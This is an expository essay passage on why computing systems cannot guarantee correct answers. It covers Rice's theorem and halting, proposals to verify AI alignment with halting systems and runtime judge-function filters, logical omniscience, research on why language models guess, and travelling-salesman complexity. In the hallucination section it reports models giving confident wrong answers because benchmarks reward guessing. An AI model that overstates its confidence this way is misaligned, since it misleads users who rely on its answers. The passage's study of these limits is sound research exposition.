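Henry Gordon Rice generalised this argument in 1953. Trevisan's *Notes on Rice's Theorem* (2015) introduces the theorem through software testing, where the problem usually begins "For a given program decide whether the function it computes is ...". By Rice's theorem, every problem of this form is undecidable unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it accepts only prime numbers, or whether it accepts finitely or infinitely many inputs. The proof follows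 the construction above, but replaces "unlock the server room" with a program that has the property in question.

The theorem is about what a program computes, and many questions about the program's text are easy to answer. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois give examples using Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer with a fixed set of internal states and an unlimited tape for memory. Counting a machine's states is enough to decide whether it has 193 of them, but no fixed procedure can decide for every machine whether it will halt when started on a blank tape.

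Questions about a program's text can usefully replace questions about its behaviour. If the robot refuses every program that contains an unlock command, and has no other way of opening doors, no program it accepts can unlock the server room. The rule will also exclude some harmless programs, such as one whose unlock command comes after an endless loop. Rice's theorem allows a test like this, which is always right when it accepts a program, but rules out one that accepts all the harmless programs and no others.

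The Illinois notes list another decidable question: whether a machine that starts with a blank tape uses at most 32 cells of it. A machine confined to 32 cells has only finitely many configurations, so a tester can run any machine until it halts, moves to a 33rd cell, or repeats a configuration and so will loop forever.

### Real machines are finite

One objection to everything so far is that Turing's machines have unlimited memory, while every real computer, including a courier robot's, has limited memory like the machine with 32 cells.

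The objection is correct about what is possible in principle. Suppose a machine has n bits of memory, counting everything about it that can change. It then has 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no outside input and makes no random choices, each state determines the next. If it has not halted after 2ⁿ steps, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat the same cycle forever. One can therefore decide whether such a machine halts by running it for 2ⁿ steps.

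A machine with 3 bits has only 8 states, so the test takes almost no time. But 300 bits, enough to store about 37 characters, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A computer that had performed a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10²⁶ steps. The test always gives the right answer eventually, but it would take far too long for any useful machine.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, make a similar reply to the objection. They add that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, which itself needs a still larger one to check it. But the second computer needs little more than twice the memory of the first. If the first machine's state takes n bits, the second needs n bits to copy it, about n more to count the steps, and a little working space. The check is hopeless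 because of the number of steps it would take.

Strachey's argument, with a time limit added, shows that in the worst case no checker can predict whether a program will halt within the limit much faster than we could find out by running it. Suppose a checker could decide whether any program halts within a trillion steps, and never needed more than a tenth of a trillion steps to do it. We could then write a program that applies this checker to its own text, loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops at once if the answer is no. A yes would be wrong because the program would never halt, and a no would be wrong because it would halt after little more than a tenth of a trillion steps, well within the limit.

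### Building only systems that halt

Melo and colleagues conclude that if nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems, designers should build only systems that are certain to halt, using parts whose properties they can prove. They focus on alignment, which they define using a judge function, a program that takes an input and the AI system's output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if all its outputs pass.

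Many neural networks already meet the halting requirement. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations for each input, then stops. If its inputs are L bits long, a tester can run all 2ᴸ of them and apply the judge function to each output. The requirement can fail when the network becomes part of an agent. A typical agent keeps calling a language model until the model produces an output that means "finished", so the agent may run forever even though each call ends. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps.

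The counter guarantees that the system halts, and it adds almost no computation. But a system that halts on every input can still have undecidable properties. For any program R, we can write a second program that reads a whole number k, runs R for k steps, and outputs "bad" if R has halted by then and "good" otherwise. This second program halts for every k, but it outputs "bad" for some k exactly when R eventually halts, and no procedure can decide that for every R. Verification also requires a limit on the inputs. A counter with the same fixed limit for every run provides one, because a system can read only a limited amount of input in a fixed number of steps.

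Even then, there may be far too many cases to check. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the scale of the problem to something like 2⁸⁰ rather than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. A million computers, each testing a billion cases a second, would take about 38 years to get through 2⁸⁰ cases. But 80 bits are only ten characters of text, and people send language models much longer requests. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that halts may still be misaligned, and that verifying it may be possible in principle but not feasible.

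Their more practical suggestion is to apply the judge function while the system is running and replace any output that fails with a default output known to pass. This takes one check per output, so nobody has to test every possible input beforehand. Their example is an image classifier that should express its confidence that a picture shows a cat as a number between 0 and 1. A final step that changes any negative number to 0 and any number above 1 to 1 guarantees a result in this range.

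A filter can enforce only what its judge function can compute, so it does not guarantee, for example, that a picture shows a cat. For many questions, nobody has a program that can recognise a true answer, and no program can exist that decides whether an arbitrary program halts.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) rejects the proposal on two grounds. First, verifying even a single finite system can take impractically long in the worst case, which Melo and colleagues largely concede. Second, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement is true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. This second objection matters if a system can keep changing into new configurations,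 but an engineer responsible for one courier with known hardware and a fixed program does not need a certificate that covers every finite machine.

### Logical omniscience

The person facing Lipman's box does not know what it contains, even though the answer follows from what is on the blackboard. Lipman calls an agent logically omniscient if it knows everything its knowledge logically implies. No real person is logically omniscient. For example, someone can know the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference without knowing all the theorems.

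Standard decision theory nevertheless assumes logical omniscience, because of how it represents uncertainty. It lists the possible states of the world, each a consistent description of how things might be, and an agent knows whatever is true in all of them. If the 10,000th digit is not a 1, no consistent state makes it a 1, so the theory treats the box as a certain $200 and predicts that any rational person will take it. Lipman adds "impossible" states, in which the box is empty, to represent someone who chooses the $100. Leonard Savage, who developed the standard theory, wondered in 1967 whether dropping the assumption of logical omniscience would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but am unable to demonstrate".

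A logically omniscient agent would notice every contradiction among its beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates how demanding this is with an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. According to the article, checking 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency means checking about 1.4 × 10⁴² pairs of beliefs, which would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

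The word "pairs" is a mistake. A set of 140 beliefs has only 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 pairs, which a laptop could check in a moment. The larger number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of rows in a truth table for 140 independent statements. A truth table lists every combination of true and false, and a set of beliefs is consistent if at least one row makes them all true. Even finishing the table in 20 billion years would require an extraordinarily fast machine that checks about 2 × 10²⁴ rows a second. At 10¹⁸ rows a second, it would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

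Checking pairs would not be enough in any case. Suppose the courier believes these three things about a parcel:

- It is in the lift or at the front desk.
- It is not in the lift.
- It is not at the front desk.

Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot. A contradiction can involve any number of beliefs, and dropping any one of them may remove the contradiction.

Unlike the halting problem, this problem can always be solved in principle, because a truth table is finite and checking every row gives the right answer. The table's size shows only that this method is impractical. Other methods skip most of the rows, but whether any method is fast in every case is an open question, known as P versus NP. The problem becomes undecidable if the beliefs can use "every" and "some" about an unlimited range of things, along with relations such as "is next to". Alonzo Church and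 Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can test all such statements for consistency.

Philosophers disagree about what this means for rationality. Some conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard for agents who could never check for it. Others keep it as an ideal to approximate, much as physicists begin with frictionless surfaces. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this comparison is weak because physicists later add the friction back, while many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final.

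The dispute does not affect the argument about guarantees, because an inconsistent set of beliefs contains at least one false belief under either standard of rationality. A courier that cannot rule out a contradiction among its beliefs therefore cannot guarantee that all of them are true. It can also miss the consequences of true beliefs. It may know every lift time and every stop on its round, and still promise a parcel by five o'clock when those facts imply that the parcel will arrive at ten past five.

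### What undecidability does not rule out

Terms such as "decidable" describe families of questions that one algorithm must answer, according to course notes from Harvey Mudd College. No single yes-or-no question is undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. The halting problem is undecidable because no one program is right about every case. It does not follow that there is some particular program for which nobody could ever determine whether it halts.

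People can often prove that a particular program halts, especially if they wrote it with a proof in mind. Suppose the courier robot starts its round with x parcels in crates and y loose parcels. At each step it either unpacks one crated parcel, which lowers x by 1 and raises y by 1, or delivers one loose parcel, which lowers y by 1. The number 2x + y falls by 1 at every step and cannot go below zero, so the program must stop. With ten crated parcels and five loose ones, it stops after exactly 25 steps, whatever order the robot chooses. The proof assumes that nobody adds parcels during the round and that each step succeeds.

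Turing described this method in 1949, thirteen years after his work on undecidability. It proves that a program finishes by finding a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. Software tools can now often find such a quantity automatically, and they have proved that programs as complicated as Windows device drivers finish. The tools return "unknown" when they cannot establish whether a program finishes. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) describe how they suggested definitions and intermediate steps to a theorem-proving program, which then verified that no program can solve the halting problem.

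A single algorithm can also correctly answer every question in some infinite families. Imamura's examples include Presburger arithmetic, the statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. One such statement is that the courier can pack any load of eight or more parcels into full boxes of three and five. (Multiplying a number by three is allowed because it is repeated addition.) The statement covers infinitely many loads, but an algorithm can establish that it is true. The same algorithm can settle every other statement in Presburger arithmetic, although it may take a very long time. Adding unrestricted multiplication makes the theory undecidable. Yet for the real numbers, which include all the fractions and square roots between the whole numbers, Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that settles statements using both addition and multiplication.

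## Whether a system can avoid error by declining to answer

The strongest simple reply to the argument that a limited system cannot guarantee correct answers is that a system that always says "I don't know" is never wrong. Nobody would want such a system, so the important question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong.

A system that avoids error by declining to answer can still answer some questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. All its definite answers are correct if the database and the calculator are correct.

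The courier robot's questions are harder because the building changes. If the robot abstained whenever its evidence fitted more than one answer, it could never say where any department is now. It could still report past deliveries from its log, since "I delivered to accounts on the fourth floor yesterday" is true even if accounts moved overnight. A weaker answer like this is often useful, but the robot must still decide where to take the next parcel.

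A more practical policy is to abstain only when an answer is too likely to be wrong. This lets a system answer more questions, but it no longer guarantees that the system avoids error, and it requires a rough estimate of how likely the system is to be right. Researchers have studied this most closely in language models.

### Why language models guess

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, in a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Later training turns the base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues asked one assistant, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

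False statements in the training text are one cause of such errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if all of its training text is true. Their proof connects generating text with judging it. Any model that generates text can also act as a judge, by accepting a text as valid if the model itself would generate it with a high enough probability. If the model judges badly, it must also generate errors:

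err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- V is the set of plausible texts that are valid, E is the set of plausible texts that are errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes.
- err_iiv is the model's misclassification rate on an "Is it valid?" test. Half the test items are valid texts drawn from the training source, and half are errors drawn at random from E. The model accepts a text if it would generate that text with a probability above 1/|E|.
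- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the training source produces texts above that threshold and how often the model does.

The proof covers the two ways of misjudging a text. In the first, the model accepts an error. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much.

Now suppose the model rejects valid texts that make up a share q of the training source, and so q/2 of the test. At least q − δ of the model's own output must then fall below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the formula.

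Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions.

Birthdays illustrate the formula. Ignoring leap years, a question about someone's birthday has one correct answer and 364 incorrect ones. If a birthday is missing from the training text and follows no pattern, the model can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

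We can estimate how often this happens by removing one birthday from the training examples at random. The chance that no other example gives the same person's birthday equals the share of examples that are one-offs. A new example is in almost the same position as the removed one, so if 20% of the training examples are one-offs, about 20% of new examples will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training data. A well-calibrated base model states dates for these people about as often as its source does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. Its error rate on birthdays is therefore at least about 20%.

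The exact bound has some small corrections. With N training examples and a share s of one-offs, it is

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For a billion examples, s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the bound is 18.9%. For a million examples it is only about 8%, so the simple rule of 20% is for very large training sets.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version that did not cover prompts or answers of "I don't know". They warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch. It gives no reason to expect errors about facts that follow a rule, such as 572 < 120,523, or facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, so the many article titles that models have invented must have another cause.

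Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration is not enough for a model to avoid error, even though it could lower the bound by increasing δ. If a model produces statements that are absent from its training data, with high probability some of the statements it can produce are false, and more data alone does not prevent this. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for arithmetic, where a calculator can produce any number of true statements that nobody has written down.

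### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about strangers' birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods.

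OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article published with the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy was two percentage points higher, but it made almost three times as many errors.

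A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. The average score for answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) With a penalty of 3, a courier that is 80% sure of a floor would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. If it is only 70% sure, it would average −0.2 points and should abstain.

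With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the 2025 figures give o4-mini −51 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. This reverses their ranking and puts both below a system that always abstains. However, neither model was given the penalty, and without it a model cannot set the right threshold for answering. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes stating the scoring rule in each question.

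They tested this idea with four models and a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table gives the results on 4,326 SimpleQA questions that did not state a scoring rule. The abstention and error rates were calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by about a percentage point.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Abstained, with check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
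|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 71% | 28% | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 49% | 44% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 4% | 49% | 47% | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 37% | 30% | 46% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced errors for every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's average score at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the rule did not eliminate overconfidence, since all four models scored below zero without the check at penalties of 3 and 9.

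Models released in spring 2026 still differed greatly in how often they guessed. The website Live in the Future gives hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on another factual test, AA-Omniscience. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, so a model can lower it by abstaining.

A penalty for wrong answers can make a system more cautious, but no finite penalty will make it answer only when it is certain. With a confidence threshold of t = 0.9, a perfectly calibrated system still answers when it has nearly a 10% chance of being wrong. As t approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, and the courier stops answering questions about where departments are now.

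### Learning when to abstain

A threshold is useful only if the system's confidence is accurate. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of improving the decision whether to answer in Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. One method trains the model itself by reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones. The other leaves the model's answers unchanged and trains a selector, an adapted copy of the model that estimates how likely a proposed answer is to be right. The system gives the answer only if this estimate is above the threshold.

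The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive, improving in some training runs and worsening in others. One difficulty is that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question. If all of them are answers, raising the penalty lowers all their rewards equally, so comparing them does not show whether abstaining would have been better.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector worked better than a filter based on the original model's own confidence. The selector answered 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong. The filter answered 20.2%, and 23.0% of its answers were wrong. These figures combine confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%.

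The improvement did not fully carry over to a second set of questions, NQ-Open. With the threshold at 85%, about 89% of the selector's answers on TriviaQA were right, consistent with the threshold. On NQ-Open only about 66% were right, and the system scored worse than if it had always abstained. This is a case of distribution shift, because Terven and colleagues had adjusted the selector's confidence using TriviaQA alone. Some of the apparent errors were valid answers that strict grading marked wrong, but a partial review by hand did not establish that answering was better than abstaining on NQ-Open.

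Models may also fail to use information they already have. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The study compared each model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention, before the model produced its first word. This comparison distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

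Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers favoured answering, and later ones favoured abstaining, but often too weakly to change the result. A small added program that used these components' activity made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often and reduced unnecessary abstentions. Better use of a model's internal signals can therefore make it more reliable and let it answer more questions, although some wrong decisions remain.

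### A limit on answering without error

Imamura shows that if a system may abstain but must never be wrong, its coverage is limited even when it has all the facts and as much time and memory as it needs.

When run on its own code, a program may output 1, output 0, output something else or never stop. We can give a system F any program and ask, "Does this program output 1 when run on its own code?" F must always finish and answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". We want F never to be wrong, and to answer "yes" or "no" for every program that outputs 0 or 1 on its own code. It may answer "I don't know" for any other program.

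No computable system can do this.

1. Suppose someone has written such an F.
2. Write a program D that takes the code of any program and asks F the question about it. If F answers "yes", D outputs 0. If F answers "no" or "I don't know", D outputs 1.
3. Run D on its own code. F always finishes, so D does too, and its output is 0 or 1. F must therefore give a definite answer about D.
4. If F answers "yes", D outputs 0, so F is wrong. If F answers "no", D outputs 1, so F is wrong again.
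5. This contradicts the supposition, so no such F exists.

The programs that output 1 and those that output 0 form two computably inseparable sets: no program that always finishes can sort the two sets into separate groups, even if it may put the remaining programs in either group. The forced-answer result ruled out error-free systems that answer everything, and Imamura's theorem also rules out error-free systems that may abstain on any program outside these two sets.

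If F is never wrong, it must output "I don't know" for D. But then D outputs 1, so the right answer is "yes", and anyone who knows that F is never wrong can work this out. We could add this answer to F, but the improved system would have a new D of its own. Every error-free system can therefore be extended, so none has the greatest possible coverage.

Running a program until it stops would give the answer for any program in either set, but F cannot always recognise the programs that never stop, because of the halting problem. Imamura notes that a system without a deadline could answer correctly about every program in the two sets and run forever on some of the others. A courier that has to respond in time cannot run forever, but it could run each program for a trillion steps, answer if the program has stopped, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never be wrong. A longer limit would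 let it answer more questions, but no fixed limit would be long enough for every program in both sets.

The same restriction applies to mathematics. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that includes enough arithmetic, no system that always finishes can answer "yes" to every statement the axioms prove and "no" to every statement they disprove. Like the forced-answer result, this is a worst-case limit.

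### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models. They imagine a world in which a function f gives the only correct output for each input. A model hallucinates in that world if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input. They prove that for every computable model there is a computable f that it hallucinates on.

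The proof pairs each stage of training with a different question and defines the correct answer to that question as something other than what the model outputs at that stage. Every stage then gets at least one question wrong. To make every stage wrong on infinitely many questions, the proof instead chooses each correct answer to differ from the model's outputs at the paired stage and all earlier ones.

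This proof starts with a model and then chooses facts that the model gets wrong. It shows that every model fails in some possible world, which need not be ours. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one, but the function built to defeat a particular model may not match anything people will ask it.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues instead that errors can be unavoidable and still very rare. This argument supports a system's reliability, but the system still cannot guarantee correct answers.

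OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The apparent conflict with Xu and colleagues comes from different definitions of hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, which normally includes "I don't know", and they require the model to cover every input. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid and let the system choose what to cover. The calculator with a database therefore hallucinates on almost every question under Xu and colleagues' definition, but on none under Kalai and colleagues' definition. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to systems that can consult outside sources of knowledge.

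A system can avoid hallucination by abstaining, as OpenAI says, but abstaining "when uncertain" prevents every error only if the system is uncertain whenever its answer would be wrong. After nine successful deliveries, the courier was confident that the accounts department was on the fourth floor, though it had moved. A staff directory would have the same problem, because it would keep listing the department there until someone recorded the move.

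## Why the best solution cannot always be found in time

The courier robot can say "I don't know" when a visitor asks for the accounts department, but it still has to choose an order for the stops on its round. To guarantee that this order is the quickest, it has to find the quickest order and show that no other is quicker.

Proving that a solution is the best can be far harder than finding it. In December 2024 Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea and looked for the shortest round trip through all of them. According to University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Helsgaun found a good tour within an hour and a better one the next day. That second tour was the shortest possible, but nobody knew this until Helsgaun's colleagues proved it. The whole project took three months and about 44 years of processor time, spread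 over many processors.

### Counting routes

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Suppose the courier has thirty stops, including the front desk, where it starts and finishes. It can visit the other 29 in 29! orders. If every trip between two stops takes equally long in both directions, reversing a round does not change its total time, so there are 29!/2 different rounds, or about 4.4 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion rounds a second would need about 140 trillion years to check them all.

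Checking every route between 22 cities to find the best one would take roughly 1,000 years at a billion routes a second, but there are much faster methods. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to solve this problem. People often wrongly take numbers like this as proof that the problem is hopeless.

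Michael Held and Richard Karp published one in 1962. Suppose the courier has visited the post room, the print room and accounts, in that order. It could also have gone to the print room first, then the post room, then accounts. The remaining stops are the same in both cases, so the slower of these two beginnings cannot be part of the quickest round, and the robot can discard it along with every round that starts that way. In general, let T(S, j) be the shortest time in which the robot can leave the front desk, visit every stop in the set S and finish at stop j. Let t(i, j) be the time from stop i to stop j. Then, if S has more than one stop,

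T(S, j) = the smallest value of T(S without j, i) + t(i, j), over every stop i in S other than j.

The robot calculates these times for small sets first and uses them for larger ones. For n stops this takes at most about n² × 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10¹² for thirty stops. At a billion steps a second, thirty stops take about a quarter of an hour and the newspaper's 22 cities take two seconds. The result is guaranteed to be the quickest round, even though the computer never timed most of the others.

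The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of how hard a problem is. Even with the Held–Karp method, though, each extra stop roughly doubles the work, so sixty stops would take about 130,000 years on the same computer.

### An eight-hour limit

*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013) argues that a robot with a fixed time limit cannot guarantee the best solution to large problems. Its example is a robot mailman that has to deliver packages in an office building during an eight-hour day.

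1. To guarantee the best route, the robot must find it and verify that no better one exists.
2. Verification takes exponential time, meaning that each addition of a fixed number of stops at least doubles the work.
3. The robot has eight hours for calculating and driving together.
4. So, if the problem is large enough, the robot does not have time to verify that its route is the best.

The evidence for the second premise comes from the available methods. Exhaustive search has to explore every branch of a tree of possible routes, and methods that discard whole branches usually still take exponential time. This does not prove that every possible method takes exponential time.

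Having exponentially many possible answers does not by itself make a problem hard. Finding the quickest way from the front desk to one particular room is an easier problem, even though the number of possible ways can also grow exponentially with the size of the building. Edsger Dijkstra's algorithm is guaranteed to find the quickest way in about n² steps for a building with n junctions. It works outwards from the front desk, each time settling the quickest way to the nearest remaining junction. Any other way to that junction would have to pass through another unsettled one, which is at least as far away, so it could not be quicker.

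Hansson and Mayer's conclusion does not need the second premise, because any method has to read the travel times, and in a large enough building even that would take more than eight hours. The premise affects how large the building has to be for this conclusion to hold. At a billion steps a second, a method that takes n² steps could handle about 5.4 million stops in eight hours, while Held–Karp could handle 34 if it had enough memory. A computer 1,000 times faster would raise these figures to 170 million and 43. If the second premise is true, the time limit matters for buildings of ordinary size, and faster computers help very little.

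### P versus NP

Whether the second premise is true depends on the best-known open question in computer science. Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient method can answer. NP is the class of those for which every "yes" has short evidence that an efficient method can check.

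The question "Is there a round of at most 44 minutes?" is in NP, because anyone can check such a round by adding up its thirty travel times. If the answer is no, nobody knows of evidence that is as easy to check for every set of stops. To guarantee that a 44-minute round is the quickest, measured in whole minutes, the robot must show both that such a round exists and that no round takes 43 minutes or less.

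A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would provide an efficient method for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is one example. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes another, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in that either all of them have efficient methods or none does.

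P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are the same. If they are, an efficient method could find the courier's best round and prove that it is best, by checking whether there is a round of at most 60 minutes, then 30, then 45, and so on until only one length is left. If they differ, no efficient method finds the quickest round for every set of stops. Hansson and Mayer's second premise therefore implies that P ≠ NP, but it is a stronger claim, because a running time such as 2^√n grows faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than an exponential.

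Whether P = NP was still an open question in December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof "by man or machine". According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs in November 2026 of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which had been considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication, whereas P ≠ NP concerns every kind of program.

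Settling whether P equals NP might not change what machines can do in practice. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP but the algorithm that proves it could be too slow to use. Existing programs could also work well on the problems people care about even if P differs from NP.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, a widely used conjecture supported the claim that verification takes exponential time. This was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "the lift works, or the stairs are open, or the parcel is not heavy". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Under ETH, there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm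 for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to a power proportional to n × log log n / √(log n). That fraction approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c. Anthropic (2026) states in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a later, elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that takes 18 pages.

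The refutation also disproves a stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH. Researchers had used the two to derive many other claims about hardness, which have now lost that support. They include these:

- Finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes exponential time.
- For finding k mutual friends among n people, trying every group of k is essentially the best method.
- Given n long lists of 0s and 1s, finding two that never have a 1 in the same position takes about as long as comparing every pair.

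Fortnow notes that these claims could still be true. The proofs that problems are NP-hard still hold, because they did not assume ETH. The new algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem. Translating a set of stops into 3-SAT creates so many variables that the improvement is lost, and the best general methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

However, the refutation removes the main support for Hansson and Mayer's second premise. Researchers can translate in the other direction, turning a 3-SAT problem into a travelling salesman problem of roughly proportional size. Under ETH, this implied that finding the shortest round trip takes exponential time. The translation still works, but it no longer implies this, because 3-SAT does not take exponential time. The premise may still be true, but it is now a conjecture.

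None of this makes real computers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions), far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will beat the standard technique used in practical SAT solvers.

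The refutation of the 3SUM conjecture in October 2026 is also a warning about other beliefs that a problem is hard. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the conjecture was that this takes about n² steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old list of reasons for believing that various problems are hard. For 3SUM, a main reason was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed. The case for P ≠ NP includes the same reason and a better one, that an efficient method for SAT would solve every problem in NP efficiently, but neither is a proof.

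However, nobody today can guarantee finding the best round for every set of a few hundred stops within eight hours, because nobody knows a method that is certain to do so. A better algorithm might make that guarantee possible, whereas the proof that no program can solve the halting problem also rules out all future algorithms.

### How exact solvers prove that a route is best

The Korean tour was one of about 2 × 10³⁶⁷³⁰⁸ possible tours. The team proved that it was the shortest by calculating a lower bound, which is a length that no tour can be shorter than.

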